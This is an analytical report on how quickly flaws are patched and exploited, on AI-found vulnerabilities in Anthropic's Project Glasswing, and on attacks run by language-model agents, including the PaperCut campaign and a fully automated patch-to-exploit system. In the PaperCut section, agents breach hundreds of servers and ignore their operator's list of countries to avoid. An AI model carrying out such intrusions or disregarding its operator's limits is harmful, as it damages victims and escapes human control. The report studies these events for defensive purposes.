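Antonio Nappa and colleagues examined patch installation on 8.4 million computers over five years in *The Attack of the Clones* (2015). They covered 1,593 flaws in ten common programs, including browsers and document readers. When an exploit became available, the median share of vulnerable computers that had the patch was at most 14%. Programs that updated automatically did better, as did security analysts' computers.

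Organisations have also been slow to patch. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that they took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws in CISA's catalogue after patches became available, and about 8% were still open after a year. Mass exploitation typically appeared on the internet within five days. The 2025 report found that organisations had completely fixed only about 54% of the edge-device flaws it examined over the year, taking a median of 32 days.

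A simple calculation shows which organisations lose most when attacks come sooner. It treats each of Mandiant's averages as the date of the first attack on one flaw, and counts the days from then until an organisation installs the patch.

| First attack | Installs on day 3 | Installs on day 14 | Installs on day 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 63 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Day 32 | 0 | 0 | 23 |
| Day 5 | 0 | 9 | 50 |
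| 7 days before the patch | 10 | 21 | 62 |

For an organisation that takes 55 days to patch, most of the added exposure came from the fall in time to attack between 2018 and 2023. The later fall to −7 days adds only 12 days of exposure, seven of which faster patching could not have avoided. This later fall matters most to organisations that already patch quickly, because one that patches in three days was safe until then.

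CISA has shortened its deadlines in response. A 2021 directive gave US civilian agencies two weeks to fix most newly listed KEVs. Its 2026 directive, BOD 26-04, prioritises flaws by risk, using factors that include evidence of exploitation, whether an attack can be automated, how much control it gives the attacker, and whether outsiders can reach the affected system. Garrity reports that the directive allows as little as three days for the most urgent flaws.

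VulnCheck's counts give a rough idea of what a three-day patching deadline could achieve. In the first half of 2026, 61% of newly exploited flaws had no known exploitation until more than a month after publication. If patches were ready on the day of publication, an organisation that installed them all within a month would have fixed those flaws before the first known attack. A three-day deadline could have raised that share to at most 77%, because the other 23% were under attack on or before the day of publication.

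Three days is more useful than this suggests, because the first attack is seldom the last. At least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server software before the patch in July 2025, and Help Net Security reports that three more did so afterwards. Schneier (2024), in *Most of 2023’s Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days*, relays a finding by the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) that attackers have most success with a flaw in the two years after its disclosure. An organisation that patches within three days avoids nearly all of that period.

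A patch doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside, though. When Citrix fixed two zero-days in its NetScaler network devices in September 2026, Mandiant's technology chief, Charles Carmakal, advised customers to look for signs of a break-in before installing the update. Patching within three days also brings back the risk Lohn described, because it leaves little time to discover that an update breaks something.

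### How much came before AI agents

Mandiant's average fell by 70 days between 2018–19 and 2025, and 58 days of that drop had occurred by 2023. In May 2025, Carlini and colleagues still judged language models inferior to human experts. Kutscher, who runs Mandiant's consulting business, wrote that the company did not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI. Capable agents could therefore explain at most a small, late part of the fall, and there is no direct evidence that they explain even that.

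In other data, the change came earlier still. Rapid7 (2023) examined 50 of the most notable flaws of 2022 and found that attackers had exploited 56% of them within seven days of disclosure. It reported this as a 12% rise on 2021 and an 87% rise on 2020, which implies shares of about 50% and 30% in those years. The median time from disclosure to exploitation was already one day in 2022, although ChatGPT wasn't released until the end of November that year. Rapid7 chose notable flaws, and fast attacks help to make a flaw notable, but that was equally true in 2020, so the selection is unlikely to explain the rise.

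Better organisation among attackers, which did not require AI, probably explains part of the change. Charrier and colleagues report that Chinese espionage groups increasingly seem to share exploits, so that several groups, rather than only the best-equipped, now use a flaw soon after disclosure. Criminals have also divided up the work, with one group breaking in and handing the victim over to another. Mandiant found that the median time between break-in and handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's malware itself.

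Better record-keeping also explains some of the drop in recorded time from disclosure to attack, though nobody knows how much. People notice attacks sooner when more of them are watching, and in the first half of 2026, 79 sources were each the first to report exploitation of at least one flaw in VulnCheck's catalogue.

The 2026 increase in N-day attacks is more likely to be an effect of AI. It came when models had become good at the necessary work, and some investigators have documented attacks by AI agents on recently disclosed flaws. But monthly CVE disclosures also more than doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, which gave attackers more flaws to choose from whether or not they used AI. VulnCheck's steady count of about 200 early exploitations is evidence against a general acceleration, at least until June.

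Comparing attack timing for easy and difficult flaws could help to separate these explanations. Mandiant's 2023 study found no consistent link between the release of an exploit and the timing of attacks. Attackers moved quickly on a simple flaw in a WordPress payment plugin once an exploit was public. They took much longer to attack a flaw in Fortinet's network devices that had immediate publicity and public exploits but took skilled work to exploit reliably. More disclosures alone would produce more early attacks on both easy and difficult flaws. If AI agents are now doing the skilled work, the delay should shrink most for difficult flaws like Fortinet's. Nobody has yet published timing data sorted by difficulty.

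## Claude Mythos Preview and the flaws found by Project Glasswing

Disclosures of new flaws more than doubled between January and August 2026, partly because defenders had begun using language models to look for flaws in their own software. The largest such effort with published results is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview. The model found flaws much faster than people could fix them. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed hundreds within weeks, but most of the flaws Anthropic reported to open-source projects still had no known patch in November.

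### What the search found

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the general public. Anthropic named eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. By the time of the announcement, the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

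Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain one. The researchers started with the highest-rated files and gave each copy of the model a different file, so that the copies wouldn't all find the same flaw. Another copy then checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

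The thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw, which let an outsider crash any OpenBSD machine that answered network connections. If there were about 40 findings, each cost roughly $500. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and also found a number of flaws. Carlini and colleagues thought the best-known one, which fuzzers had missed for years, would be hard to exploit.

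### How often the model was right

Anthropic hired security contractors to check the model's reports before sending them out. As of April, they had reviewed 198 reports. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%, but later, larger checks produced less favourable results.

| Reviewers | Findings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors, by April | 198 reports | Same severity rating as the model for 89% |
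| Mostly outside firms, by May | 1,752 that the model rated high or critical | 90.6% real; 62.4% high or critical |
| Maintainers, by late August | Those that both the model and a maintainer had rated | Maintainers rated 51.3% high or critical; the model, 91.5% |

False alarms explain only part of the difference. Among the real flaws in the May figures, 69% deserved a high or critical rating, still well below what the first check suggested. Garrity (2026) reports the maintainers' ratings in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, and suspects that the model judged severity from a generic prompt rather than a specialist's instructions.

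The model rarely reported a bug that didn't exist. By 2 November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2% of them, according to Anthropic's public dashboard (2026). But the confirmed findings include flaws somebody had already reported, and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix because attackers can't normally reach them.

The developers of curl had a worse experience. Garrity reports that Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, described five findings from Mythos, of which three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a vulnerability. Five findings are too few to contradict the dashboard, but they show that an individual maintainer can fare worse than a high average suggests, and maintainers have to investigate each report to learn which kind it is.

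Bug reports are most reliable when a program can check them. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because a standard tool detects when a program accesses memory it shouldn't. All 112 bugs that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, reported to Firefox's developers were real. There is no comparable tool for determining whether a bug matters to users.

### Firefox

Before it received Mythos Preview, Mozilla built its own bug-search system on top of its fuzzing machines, starting after Anthropic sent it the first bugs in February. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that the model had to produce a test that triggered the bug, which eliminated most speculative reports. The system also removed duplicates and tracked each bug until a fix reached users. Once the system was in place, Mozilla could easily switch to a better model.

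Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in total that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Its AI system found about four-fifths of the 423, outsiders reported 41, and older methods such as fuzzing found around 37. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

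Mozilla rates a bug as high if something as ordinary as visiting a web page could trigger it, even if nobody has shown how to exploit it. It rates most bugs by the kind of crash they cause and seldom builds an exploit, because its engineers would rather spend the time finding and fixing more bugs. An attacker would also usually need to combine several flaws, since Firefox handles web pages in a sandbox, a restricted process with little access to the rest of the computer. The 180 high-rated flaws were therefore not 180 ways to take over a computer, though some could have served as one step in doing so.

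People had previously found several ways out of Firefox's sandbox that relied on the same technique, and Mozilla had changed the browser's design to block all of them at once. The records of the AI search show that the model tried that technique many times without success. A design change like this also protects against flaws nobody has found yet, which fixing bugs one at a time can't do.

Mozilla wrote in its April announcement, *The zero-days are numbered*, that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." Schneier (2026) agreed in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* that the technology favours defenders, provided they can get patches to users quickly. Firefox meets that condition better than most software because Mozilla controls the code, pays engineers to fix it and updates most users' browsers automatically, much as Google does with Chrome.

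### Waiting for patches

Anthropic also used its models to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, and progress there was much slower. When it announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it had found. Openwall (2026), a security project that runs a mailing list for open-source developers, recorded the dashboard's first figures in May, and Anthropic has since updated them.

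| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reports sent to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known patches | 97 | 629 |
| Reports with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reports with a known patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those early reports would still have had no known fix more than five months later. That estimate is probably somewhat high, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it and Anthropic later found that many of its reports were duplicates. Still, by comparison, developers fixed the median bug from OSS-Fuzz in less than a week.

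Anthropic wrote in May that serious bugs found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch. That average can only include bugs that already had a patch, so it leaves out bugs that are slow to patch, just as recent figures for time to exploit leave out slow attacks.

Much of the delay came before maintainers were told about the flaws. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 reports through this route. Some of the others were duplicates or already known, and many were waiting because there weren't enough people to write them up. Anthropic sent another 3,225 reports directly, without an outside check, in some cases at the maintainers' request.

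A patch from the developers may also take a long time to reach users. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use, which would have let an attacker pose as a bank's website. The library's developers have fixed the flaw, but device makers then have to build the new version into an update, which owners have to install. The dashboard can't show how many owners have installed it.

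### The stalled ledger

Anthropic can't publish details of an unpatched flaw without helping attackers, so it publishes a disclosure ledger that lists a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of each report. When the full report comes out, anyone can compute its hash and confirm that Anthropic hasn't altered it.

Garrity complained in July that the ledger still had the 1,611 entries it had started with in May, although more than 150 findings had passed their deadline for publication. He could link only 126 published CVEs to the 23,019 claimed findings, and knew of attacks on just one of those flaws, in the web publishing program Ghost. In June, Schneier (2026) had called the data fishy in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* because almost none of the flaws had patches and Anthropic was asking people to trust it.

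Anthropic updated the ledger on 26 August, 2 October and 2 November, by which time it had 7,349 entries. The findings had 230 CVE records and 503 advisories on the code-hosting site GitHub. On the dashboard, Anthropic attributes the gap between flaws found and flaws reported to the time people need to check them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains several corrections, including the removal of duplicates, but gives no reason for the three months without an update.

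The August update did not satisfy Garrity, who could find only 202 fixed flaws in the ledger although the dashboard listed 421 patches. He also noticed that Anthropic had withdrawn more entries than maintainers had fixed, and took this as a reason to doubt its low rate of false alarms. The withdrawals are easier to explain than the gap in patches, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits a report and publishes a new hash.

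The hashes only partly address Schneier's objection. They show that Anthropic had written a report by a certain date, but not that the flaw in it was real. Outsiders can't judge that until the report or a patch is public.

Projects count CVEs in different ways, so the small number of CVEs is not good evidence that the findings were worthless. Mozilla, for example, put 316 bugs, including many of those found by Mythos Preview, into three CVE entries.

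### The load on maintainers

Open-source maintainers were already struggling with poor AI-written reports, and accurate reports also take work to handle. Several maintainers told Anthropic they had no spare capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

Most of Anthropic's funding went towards finding flaws. The company offered up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview and donated $4 million to open-source organisations. In August it added $35 million in credits to help open-source developers fix flaws, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Credits can pay for a model to draft a patch, but a volunteer still needs time to review it.

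Some reports arrived too late to be useful. Garrity found 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck also describes how another company, AISLE, found a flaw in OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported the flaw.

These collisions are some evidence of how often attackers and defenders would find the same flaws. Eighteen cases don't give a rate, and some of the other finders may have been people. But together with the many duplicates among Anthropic's own reports, they suggest that similar searches overlap, which should help defenders in the end. Until fixes exist, the overlap makes the 4,458 open reports more worrying, because an attacker could find many of the same flaws without seeing the reports.

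Administrators have more work too. Anthropic reported in May that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. Microsoft had said that the number of new patches it releases would keep growing for some time. Administrators have to test and install all of these, whether or not AI found the flaws. Three security organisations concluded in a joint report, cited by CyberScoop, that attackers using AI would probably overwhelm many organisations in the near term by finding and exploiting flaws before defenders could patch them.

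### Repairs written by AI

Companies have patched their own code much faster than open-source projects have. In May, Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that searches a company's software for flaws and proposes fixes. In its first three weeks, companies used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. On the day Anthropic published that figure, its dashboard showed 97 patches in open-source projects.

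The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because outsiders can't check how serious the companies' flaws were or how well the patches worked, and a company can easily fix many trivial bugs in three weeks. But Anthropic's explanation is sensible. A company can change its own code as soon as its engineers approve, while an open-source fix has to go through private disclosure and usually depends on a volunteer.

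Google's CodeMender can draft patches for open-source projects, but people still have to check them. When researchers had Claude Code repair the flaws from DARPA's 2025 contest, checking the patches took a week. If models become reliable enough for maintainers to accept patches with little review, the backlog could shrink quickly.

### Are AI-found flaws more dangerous?

VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited AI-found flaws at about the same rate as flaws in general, but its figure of 1.3% is based on only 14 exploited flaws. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%. Poireault explains that the AI-found flaws come from Garrity's tracking of Project Glasswing and from a research group at Berkeley.

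The comparison may also make AI-found vulnerabilities look safer than they are. The overall figure counts every flaw that attackers were first known to exploit in the first half of 2026, including many published years earlier. Attackers exploited only about 200 of that half-year's new CVEs, or roughly 0.6%, within 31 days of publication. Most of the AI-found flaws were probably recent too, so attackers may have exploited them up to twice as often as other flaws of the same age. But some of the AI-found flaws had been public for more than 31 days, which would account for part of the difference.

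Google Threat Intelligence Group compared the flaws themselves. Half of those it identified as probably found by AI allowed remote code execution, in which an attacker runs code of their own choosing on someone else's machine. The share for other flaws was 26%. Google's own risk ratings, reported by Markovic, also differed:

| Google's rating | Probably found by AI | Other flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 39% | 69% |
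| Medium risk | 58% | 28% |
| Remainder | 3% | 3% |

AI-found flaws were much more likely than other flaws to be rated medium-risk, but no more likely to be rated any higher. Attackers mostly exploited high-risk flaws in 2026, which may explain why AI-found flaws can be worse on average without attackers exploiting many of them.

Google thinks the difference arises mainly because researchers tend to point their AI agents at important infrastructure, where a flaw is more likely to be serious. The figures therefore don't show that a model finds worse flaws than a person would in the same program. Google also believes that public data miss many flaws found by AI, because CVE entries have no standard label for them and cloud companies often fix their own services without requesting an entry.

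Neither company's data can show how many attacks the repairs prevented.

### Will the number of flaws fall?

Schneier has forecast that the number of reported flaws will rise and then fall. This would make sense if AI is now finding flaws that built up over decades, and if developers start using it to check new code before release. The fall would come sooner if programmers introduced fewer new flaws, and later if AI helped them write much more software.

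Epoch AI, a research group, counted serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 large software organisations. This count excludes the many minor entries from less established sources. The total for June 2026 was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Epoch AI notes that greater interest in looking for bugs may have caused part of the increase.

Monthly disclosures across all organisations show no sign of a fall yet, and were still rising in August. Greig reports that the US agency CISA had counted more than 67,000 new CVEs in 2026 by late September, and that experts expected about 96,000 by the end of the year. That would mean roughly 9,000 a month for the rest of the year, slightly fewer than in August, so the experts seem to have expected the growth to stop. The growth began well before Mythos Preview, as CVE submissions to the main US database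 rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025.

A fall in the number of bugs should appear first in a product like Firefox, whose developers constantly search for them and fix what they find. Soon after the April release, Mozilla wrote that it had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden bugs. It planned to have the model check each code change as engineers made it, the step most likely to reduce the number permanently.

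### Defenders first

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it expected other companies to have equally capable models soon, and believed nobody yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent their misuse. Its partners also maintain software that many other organisations depend on, so one repair can protect many people. For example, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its main systems, 400 of them serious.

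A head start helps defenders much less if they can't fix what they find. In the earlier illustration with 100 flaws, an attacker who finds 10% of them is left with five if the defender finds half and everyone installs the fixes. In November, only 12% of Anthropic's reports had a known patch. If the defender has fixed only that share of its discoveries, the attacker is left with more than nine. By this measure, early access helped Firefox a great deal but did little during the first months for projects with no staff to handle the reports.

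Partners originally had to keep their findings inside the programme, a rule some had requested because they feared becoming targets. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic relaxed the rule in May after lawmakers and others argued that it put smaller organisations outside the programme at a disadvantage. Partners could then share what they learned with outsiders, within the usual rules on disclosure.

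In June the programme admitted another 150 organisations, including power, water and healthcare companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for access over the preceding two months. OpenAI was vetting users for its own security models in a similar way, so two private companies were deciding who could defend themselves with the best tools. Small firms, which often patch slowly, were the least likely to get access.

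Mythos Preview's lead over models from other top US companies was short. The UK AI Security Institute judged OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about as capable in its cyber tests. But OpenAI also restricted access, so criminals did not immediately gain the same abilities. Mythos Preview's lead over models that anyone can download may have lasted longer, judging by the Chinese model Kimi K3's failure in July's government tests.

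On 6 October, Anthropic replaced the Glasswing arrangements with a larger version of its Cyber Verification Program. Security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access, all of which include Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 with fewer of the usual blocks on security work. Existing Glasswing members move to the level called Specialized Access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that applicants need a paid account but no longer have to belong to a large organisation chosen by Anthropic. This should help smaller defenders, but Anthropic must now judge many more applicants, any of whom might be lying about their purpose. The rules have no effect on attackers who use other developers' models.

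## Exploits written by language-model agents, in tests and in attacks

What attackers can do with other developers' models depends on how well those models write exploits. In tests published in April 2026, Anthropic's best model exploited Firefox flaws that its predecessor could hardly exploit. By autumn, attackers were using language models to break into real organisations, mostly through flaws that already had a patch.

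### Tests on Firefox and Linux

Carlini and colleagues tested two models on flaws in Firefox that Mozilla had already patched. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Many of these successes could have come from the same easily exploited flaw. The test left out Firefox's sandbox, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape it.

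Another of their tests resembled the work of an attacker who studies published flaws. They gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux kernel flaws from 2024 and 2025. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable, and for more than half of those it wrote an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Only a year earlier, Kurmus and colleagues had described writing such exploits as highly skilled and hard to automate.

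The model did much worse when it also had to find the flaw. Anthropic ran it once on each of about 7,000 starting points in OSS-Fuzz projects, and it took control of ten fully patched programs, or about one per 700 runs. Opus 4.6 did not take control of any. An attacker who wanted to get into one particular program would probably have failed, but ten new ways in would be useful to someone who didn't mind which program they attacked.

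These tests leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. The model works on its own copy of the program, knows the exact version, and can crash it as often as it likes without anyone noticing. A company's server may have unusual settings, sit behind a firewall and raise an alarm after the first failed attempt. Even a successful exploit often gives the intruder access to only one machine, which may hold nothing of value. But a determined attacker can pay for far more attempts than a researcher makes in a test, and can step in when the model gets stuck.

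### A zero-day exploit that Google believes AI helped to make

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described the first case of an attacker having a zero-day exploit that Google believed was developed with AI. Several well-known criminal groups had planned to use the exploit together in a mass attack. It let an intruder bypass two-factor authentication in a popular open-source program for administering computers over the web. Google told the program's maker about the flaw and disrupted the operation, and thinks it may have done so before the criminals used the exploit.

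The exploit was less powerful than EternalBlue because it required a valid username and password. But criminals can buy stolen passwords in bulk, and two-factor authentication is the main protection against their use.

Google had "high confidence" that a model had helped find and exploit the flaw, although it didn't think the model was its own, Gemini. The script contained long, textbook-style explanations and a severity score that the model had made up, which is good evidence that a model wrote it. The evidence that a model also found the flaw is weaker, since a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the script. Google's argument rests partly on the type of flaw, which was a mistaken assumption about whom to trust that a programmer had written into the code. The flaw never made the program crash, so a fuzzer would have had nothing to detect, but a model that reads code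 can notice that one rule contradicts another.

This was the first such exploit that Google recognised, but more careful attackers may have made earlier ones and avoided recognition by deleting the explanations.

### PaperCut, from advisory to 440 victims

The best-documented attack by AI agents took place over three days around the start of September 2026. It targeted PaperCut, a print-management program that many schools and companies run on their own servers. GreyNoise, a company that runs decoy machines to study attackers, had been watching the attacker's IP address since July and reconstructed the campaign almost minute by minute.

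| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 August | PaperCut publishes its security advisory |
| 31 August, 14:44 | The attacker, probably a Russian speaker, starts work |
| 31 August, 18:39 | First break-in at a real victim, in Australia |
| 31 August, 21:00 | Full control of that victim's network |
| 1 September, 08:30 | The main campaign begins, and reaches 11 organisations in 26 seconds |
| 1 September, 09:30 | 78 victims |
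| 1 September, 23:12 | More than 223 victims |
| 2 September, 15:45 | Last recorded break-in |

The PaperCut attacker went from an empty folder to a working exploit and a first victim in just under four hours. RAND's specialists took a median of 22 days to write an exploit, but they worked on secret flaws with no patch to learn from, while the attacker had the advisory and both the patched and unpatched versions of the program. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* that researchers had already used language models to build exploits for the same PaperCut flaws within a day of disclosure.

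The attacker therefore did not begin until most of the time between the advisory and the first attack had passed. Organisations that installed the fix within three days avoided the attack. The next attacker may not wait until the fourth day, in which case a three-day deadline would be too slow.

In total, the attacker broke into at least 440 PaperCut servers, which GreyNoise linked to 395 named organisations in 48 countries. What the attacker obtained varied widely.

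| What the attacker obtained | Victims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the PaperCut server | 440 | 100% |
| Login details | 280 | 64% |
| Secrets belonging to the operating system or the wider network | 147 | 33% |
| Full control of the organisation's network | 12 | 3% |

The figure of 12 may be slightly too low. GreyNoise's timeline includes a complete takeover at the first Australian victim, but its table by country shows no complete takeovers in Australia.

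The other 97% did not necessarily defend themselves successfully. According to GreyNoise, the attacker didn't follow up every break-in straight away, and the agents needed between 5 and 144 minutes to take over the networks they did. Eight of the takeovers seem to have been among the 78 victims of the first hour, or about one in ten. At that rate, the attacker would have taken over about 45 networks by the end. The agents apparently broke in faster than anyone could use the results. This lends some support to the view that exploits were not the only bottleneck, although agents that worked through the list more patiently could remove that bottleneck too.

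Ordinary defences made a difference. On 1 September a Cloudflare firewall, which filters web traffic before it reaches a server, blocked an attempt on one target. But some victims had never patched two flaws from 2021, and the attacker used those to take over their networks.

Education accounted for 204 of the 440 victims, and at one American high school the agents went from the first break-in to full control in seven minutes. Murphy and Stone had predicted that agents would expose organisations like these, which skilled attackers had been too busy to target. But GreyNoise thinks so many victims were schools simply because many schools use PaperCut, and the attacker doesn't appear to have singled them out.

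A person was still in charge, and at one point on the first afternoon the software stopped to ask the attacker for permission to continue. The attacker had also listed 28 countries to avoid, beginning with Russia and China, but the agents did not always follow the list. GreyNoise's table shows 20 victims in eight of those countries, including nine in South Africa and one in China. Ignoring such a list could be dangerous for an agent's owner, because criminals in Russia have traditionally avoided victims at home so that the police there leave them alone.

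GreyNoise could not tell what the attacker wanted. The attacker may have planned to sell the access to other criminals, and earlier attacks through PaperCut had ended in extortion. GreyNoise and several incident-response companies worked around the clock to warn the victims, which may have prevented some harm.

### From patch to attack without a person

In the November edition of its report, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a system that wrote and launched exploits without a person carrying out the steps. Investigators found it on a server that its operator had left open to the internet. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, explains that the system watched popular web applications for new patches, worked out which flaw each patch had fixed, wrote an exploit and ran it. Brumley and colleagues had warned in 2008 that anyone who received a patch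 should be considered armed with an exploit, but their own tool could not carry out most of the later steps.

CyberScoop's headline, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026), went further than the evidence. Otto writes that no human took part at any stage of the intrusion, but he quotes Google as saying only that attackers had automated "vulnerability discovery and exploitation without a human in the loop for the first time." That covers getting in, but not necessarily what the intruder did afterwards.

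It is also unclear how much the system achieved. The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, and the server held data stolen from victims. Some or all of that data may have come from ordinary password-guessing tools, which the operator also had. A note in the system's settings described it as a "pilot". The system is strong evidence that criminals have automated the step from patch to attack, but it provides little evidence of how often the resulting attacks work.

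Other attackers are using software published for penetration testers. Otto reports attempted attacks with such software against an American aerospace organisation and organisations across Asia. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had been using one such program since at least August, in industries including finance, healthcare and energy.

Google says these systems "trade stealth for velocity". They generate a lot of unusual traffic, so a defender who monitors traffic has a good chance of noticing them. But the organisations that patch most slowly are often those with nobody monitoring it. Google also expects the systems to become stealthier as the models improve.

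### The PHP flaws

In October, attackers learned of two serious flaws in PHP before the patches came out. PHP is the programming language behind about 70% of the websites whose language is known, and an outsider could use the flaws to take over a server running any version from the past decade. Researchers at the security firms Calif and Wiz had found the flaws in August with help from an OpenAI project, and the PHP Foundation planned to release patches on 21 October.

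| Date in October 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 | Somebody tries to exploit the flaws on one of Amazon's decoy servers |
| 20 | A user of the forum Hacker News leaks some details |
| 21, about 02:00 GMT | More exploits reach Amazon's decoys |
| 21, 14:00 GMT | Scheduled release of the patches |
| 26 | CISA lists both flaws as known exploited vulnerabilities |
| 28 | GreyNoise sees the first successful attack on its own decoys |

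*PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Amazon doesn't know how the first attacker learned of the flaws. The forum leak came three days later, so it cannot explain it. Somebody involved in preparing the fix may have leaked the flaws, or the attacker may have found them independently, with or without AI. Amazon could not say whether the early attempts would have worked on a real website.

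The release of the patches set off a surge of attempted attacks. Cloudflare's chief executive counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before disclosure, hundreds of thousands within two hours afterwards, and then millions. In 2012, Bilge and Dumitraş had likewise found that attacks multiplied after a zero-day became public.

GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) recorded 209,276 of these attempts by 28 October, of which only two succeeded, both from the same address. This ratio understates the danger of the flaws, because an attempt can succeed only on a decoy that is vulnerable. Another reason for the failures, according to Google, is that most of the hundreds of supposed exploits that appeared online within days of the patch didn't work. These had probably come from language models, and they wasted the time of attackers who tried them and of defenders who had to find out which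 exploits were real.

A few attackers did succeed. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reports that hackers linked to China compromised 24 firewalls and got into a network connected to the US government. There is no public evidence that they used AI to write their exploit. The case shows how much harm a week's delay can do when a flaw is this widespread, whether a person or an AI writes the exploit.

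Patches were available only for PHP 8.2 and later. Websites on older versions will stay vulnerable until somebody upgrades PHP, which can mean rewriting parts of the site.

### Can developers still prepare a fix in private?

The PHP researchers followed the usual practice of telling the developers privately and keeping quiet until a patch was ready. This period of secrecy is called an embargo.

The blogger in Schneier's September post, whose agents found an unpublished flaw from a rough idea of it, was Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the programming language OCaml. He could have used the flaw to attack people well before the patch came out. The programmer Simon Willison concluded that open-source embargoes cannot work when flaws are found this quickly.

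A rumour helps an attacker by narrowing the search. Suppose a program has 1,000 files and having an agent examine each one costs $20. Searching the whole program would cost $20,000, and the attacker wouldn't know whether there was anything to find. A rumour that the flaw is in the image-reading code might reduce the search to ten files and the cost to $200. The attacker would also know there was a flaw to find, so it would make sense to run the agents again if they failed the first time.

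This success by an experienced developer shows that developers must now avoid leaking hints of a flaw, as well as its details. An unusual burst of activity on one part of the code could be such a hint, and hints are hard to avoid in open-source projects because much of the work is public. One success doesn't show how often other people would succeed, or how often vaguer rumours would be enough.

Readers of Schneier's blog passed on three of Madhavapeddy's proposals. Each would help with part of the problem.

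Developers could prepare security fixes in private. This would remove the most obvious hints, but it would also shut out many of the volunteers who might have spotted a mistake in the fix. It gives no protection once the patch is out, when a system like the one Google found can start work immediately. The flaw could also leak before then. If each organisation that knows about it has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 10% with ten organisations and 39% with fifty.

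Many projects publish their fixes together on a fixed date. Releasing each fix as soon as it is ready would shorten the time in which a rumour is useful. But administrators would have to install updates more often and at unpredictable times, with less testing of each one. For those who patch late, frequent releases would mainly give attackers more patches to study.

Companies such as Cloudflare that carry traffic for many websites can block requests that look like an attack on a particular flaw before they reach the server. This is called virtual patching, and it protects customers who haven't installed the real patch. A firewall of this type protected one PaperCut target. But it covers only traffic that passes through such a company, and small organisations may not pay for one. A filter can also block legitimate visitors or miss a new version of the attack. To have a filter ready on the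 first day, the developers must tell the company about the flaw beforehand, which increases the number of people who know about it early.

Of the three, virtual patching seems the most useful in the short term because it doesn't depend on thousands of administrators acting quickly. But it would make the safety of much of the web depend on a few companies.

In October, after the PHP leak, French public bodies, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre and the University of Vienna took websites offline until they could install the patches. This is the safest option but also the most disruptive. A university can manage without its website for a day, but a hospital may not be able to manage without its appointment system. If such emergencies become common, organisations will grow less willing to take systems offline.

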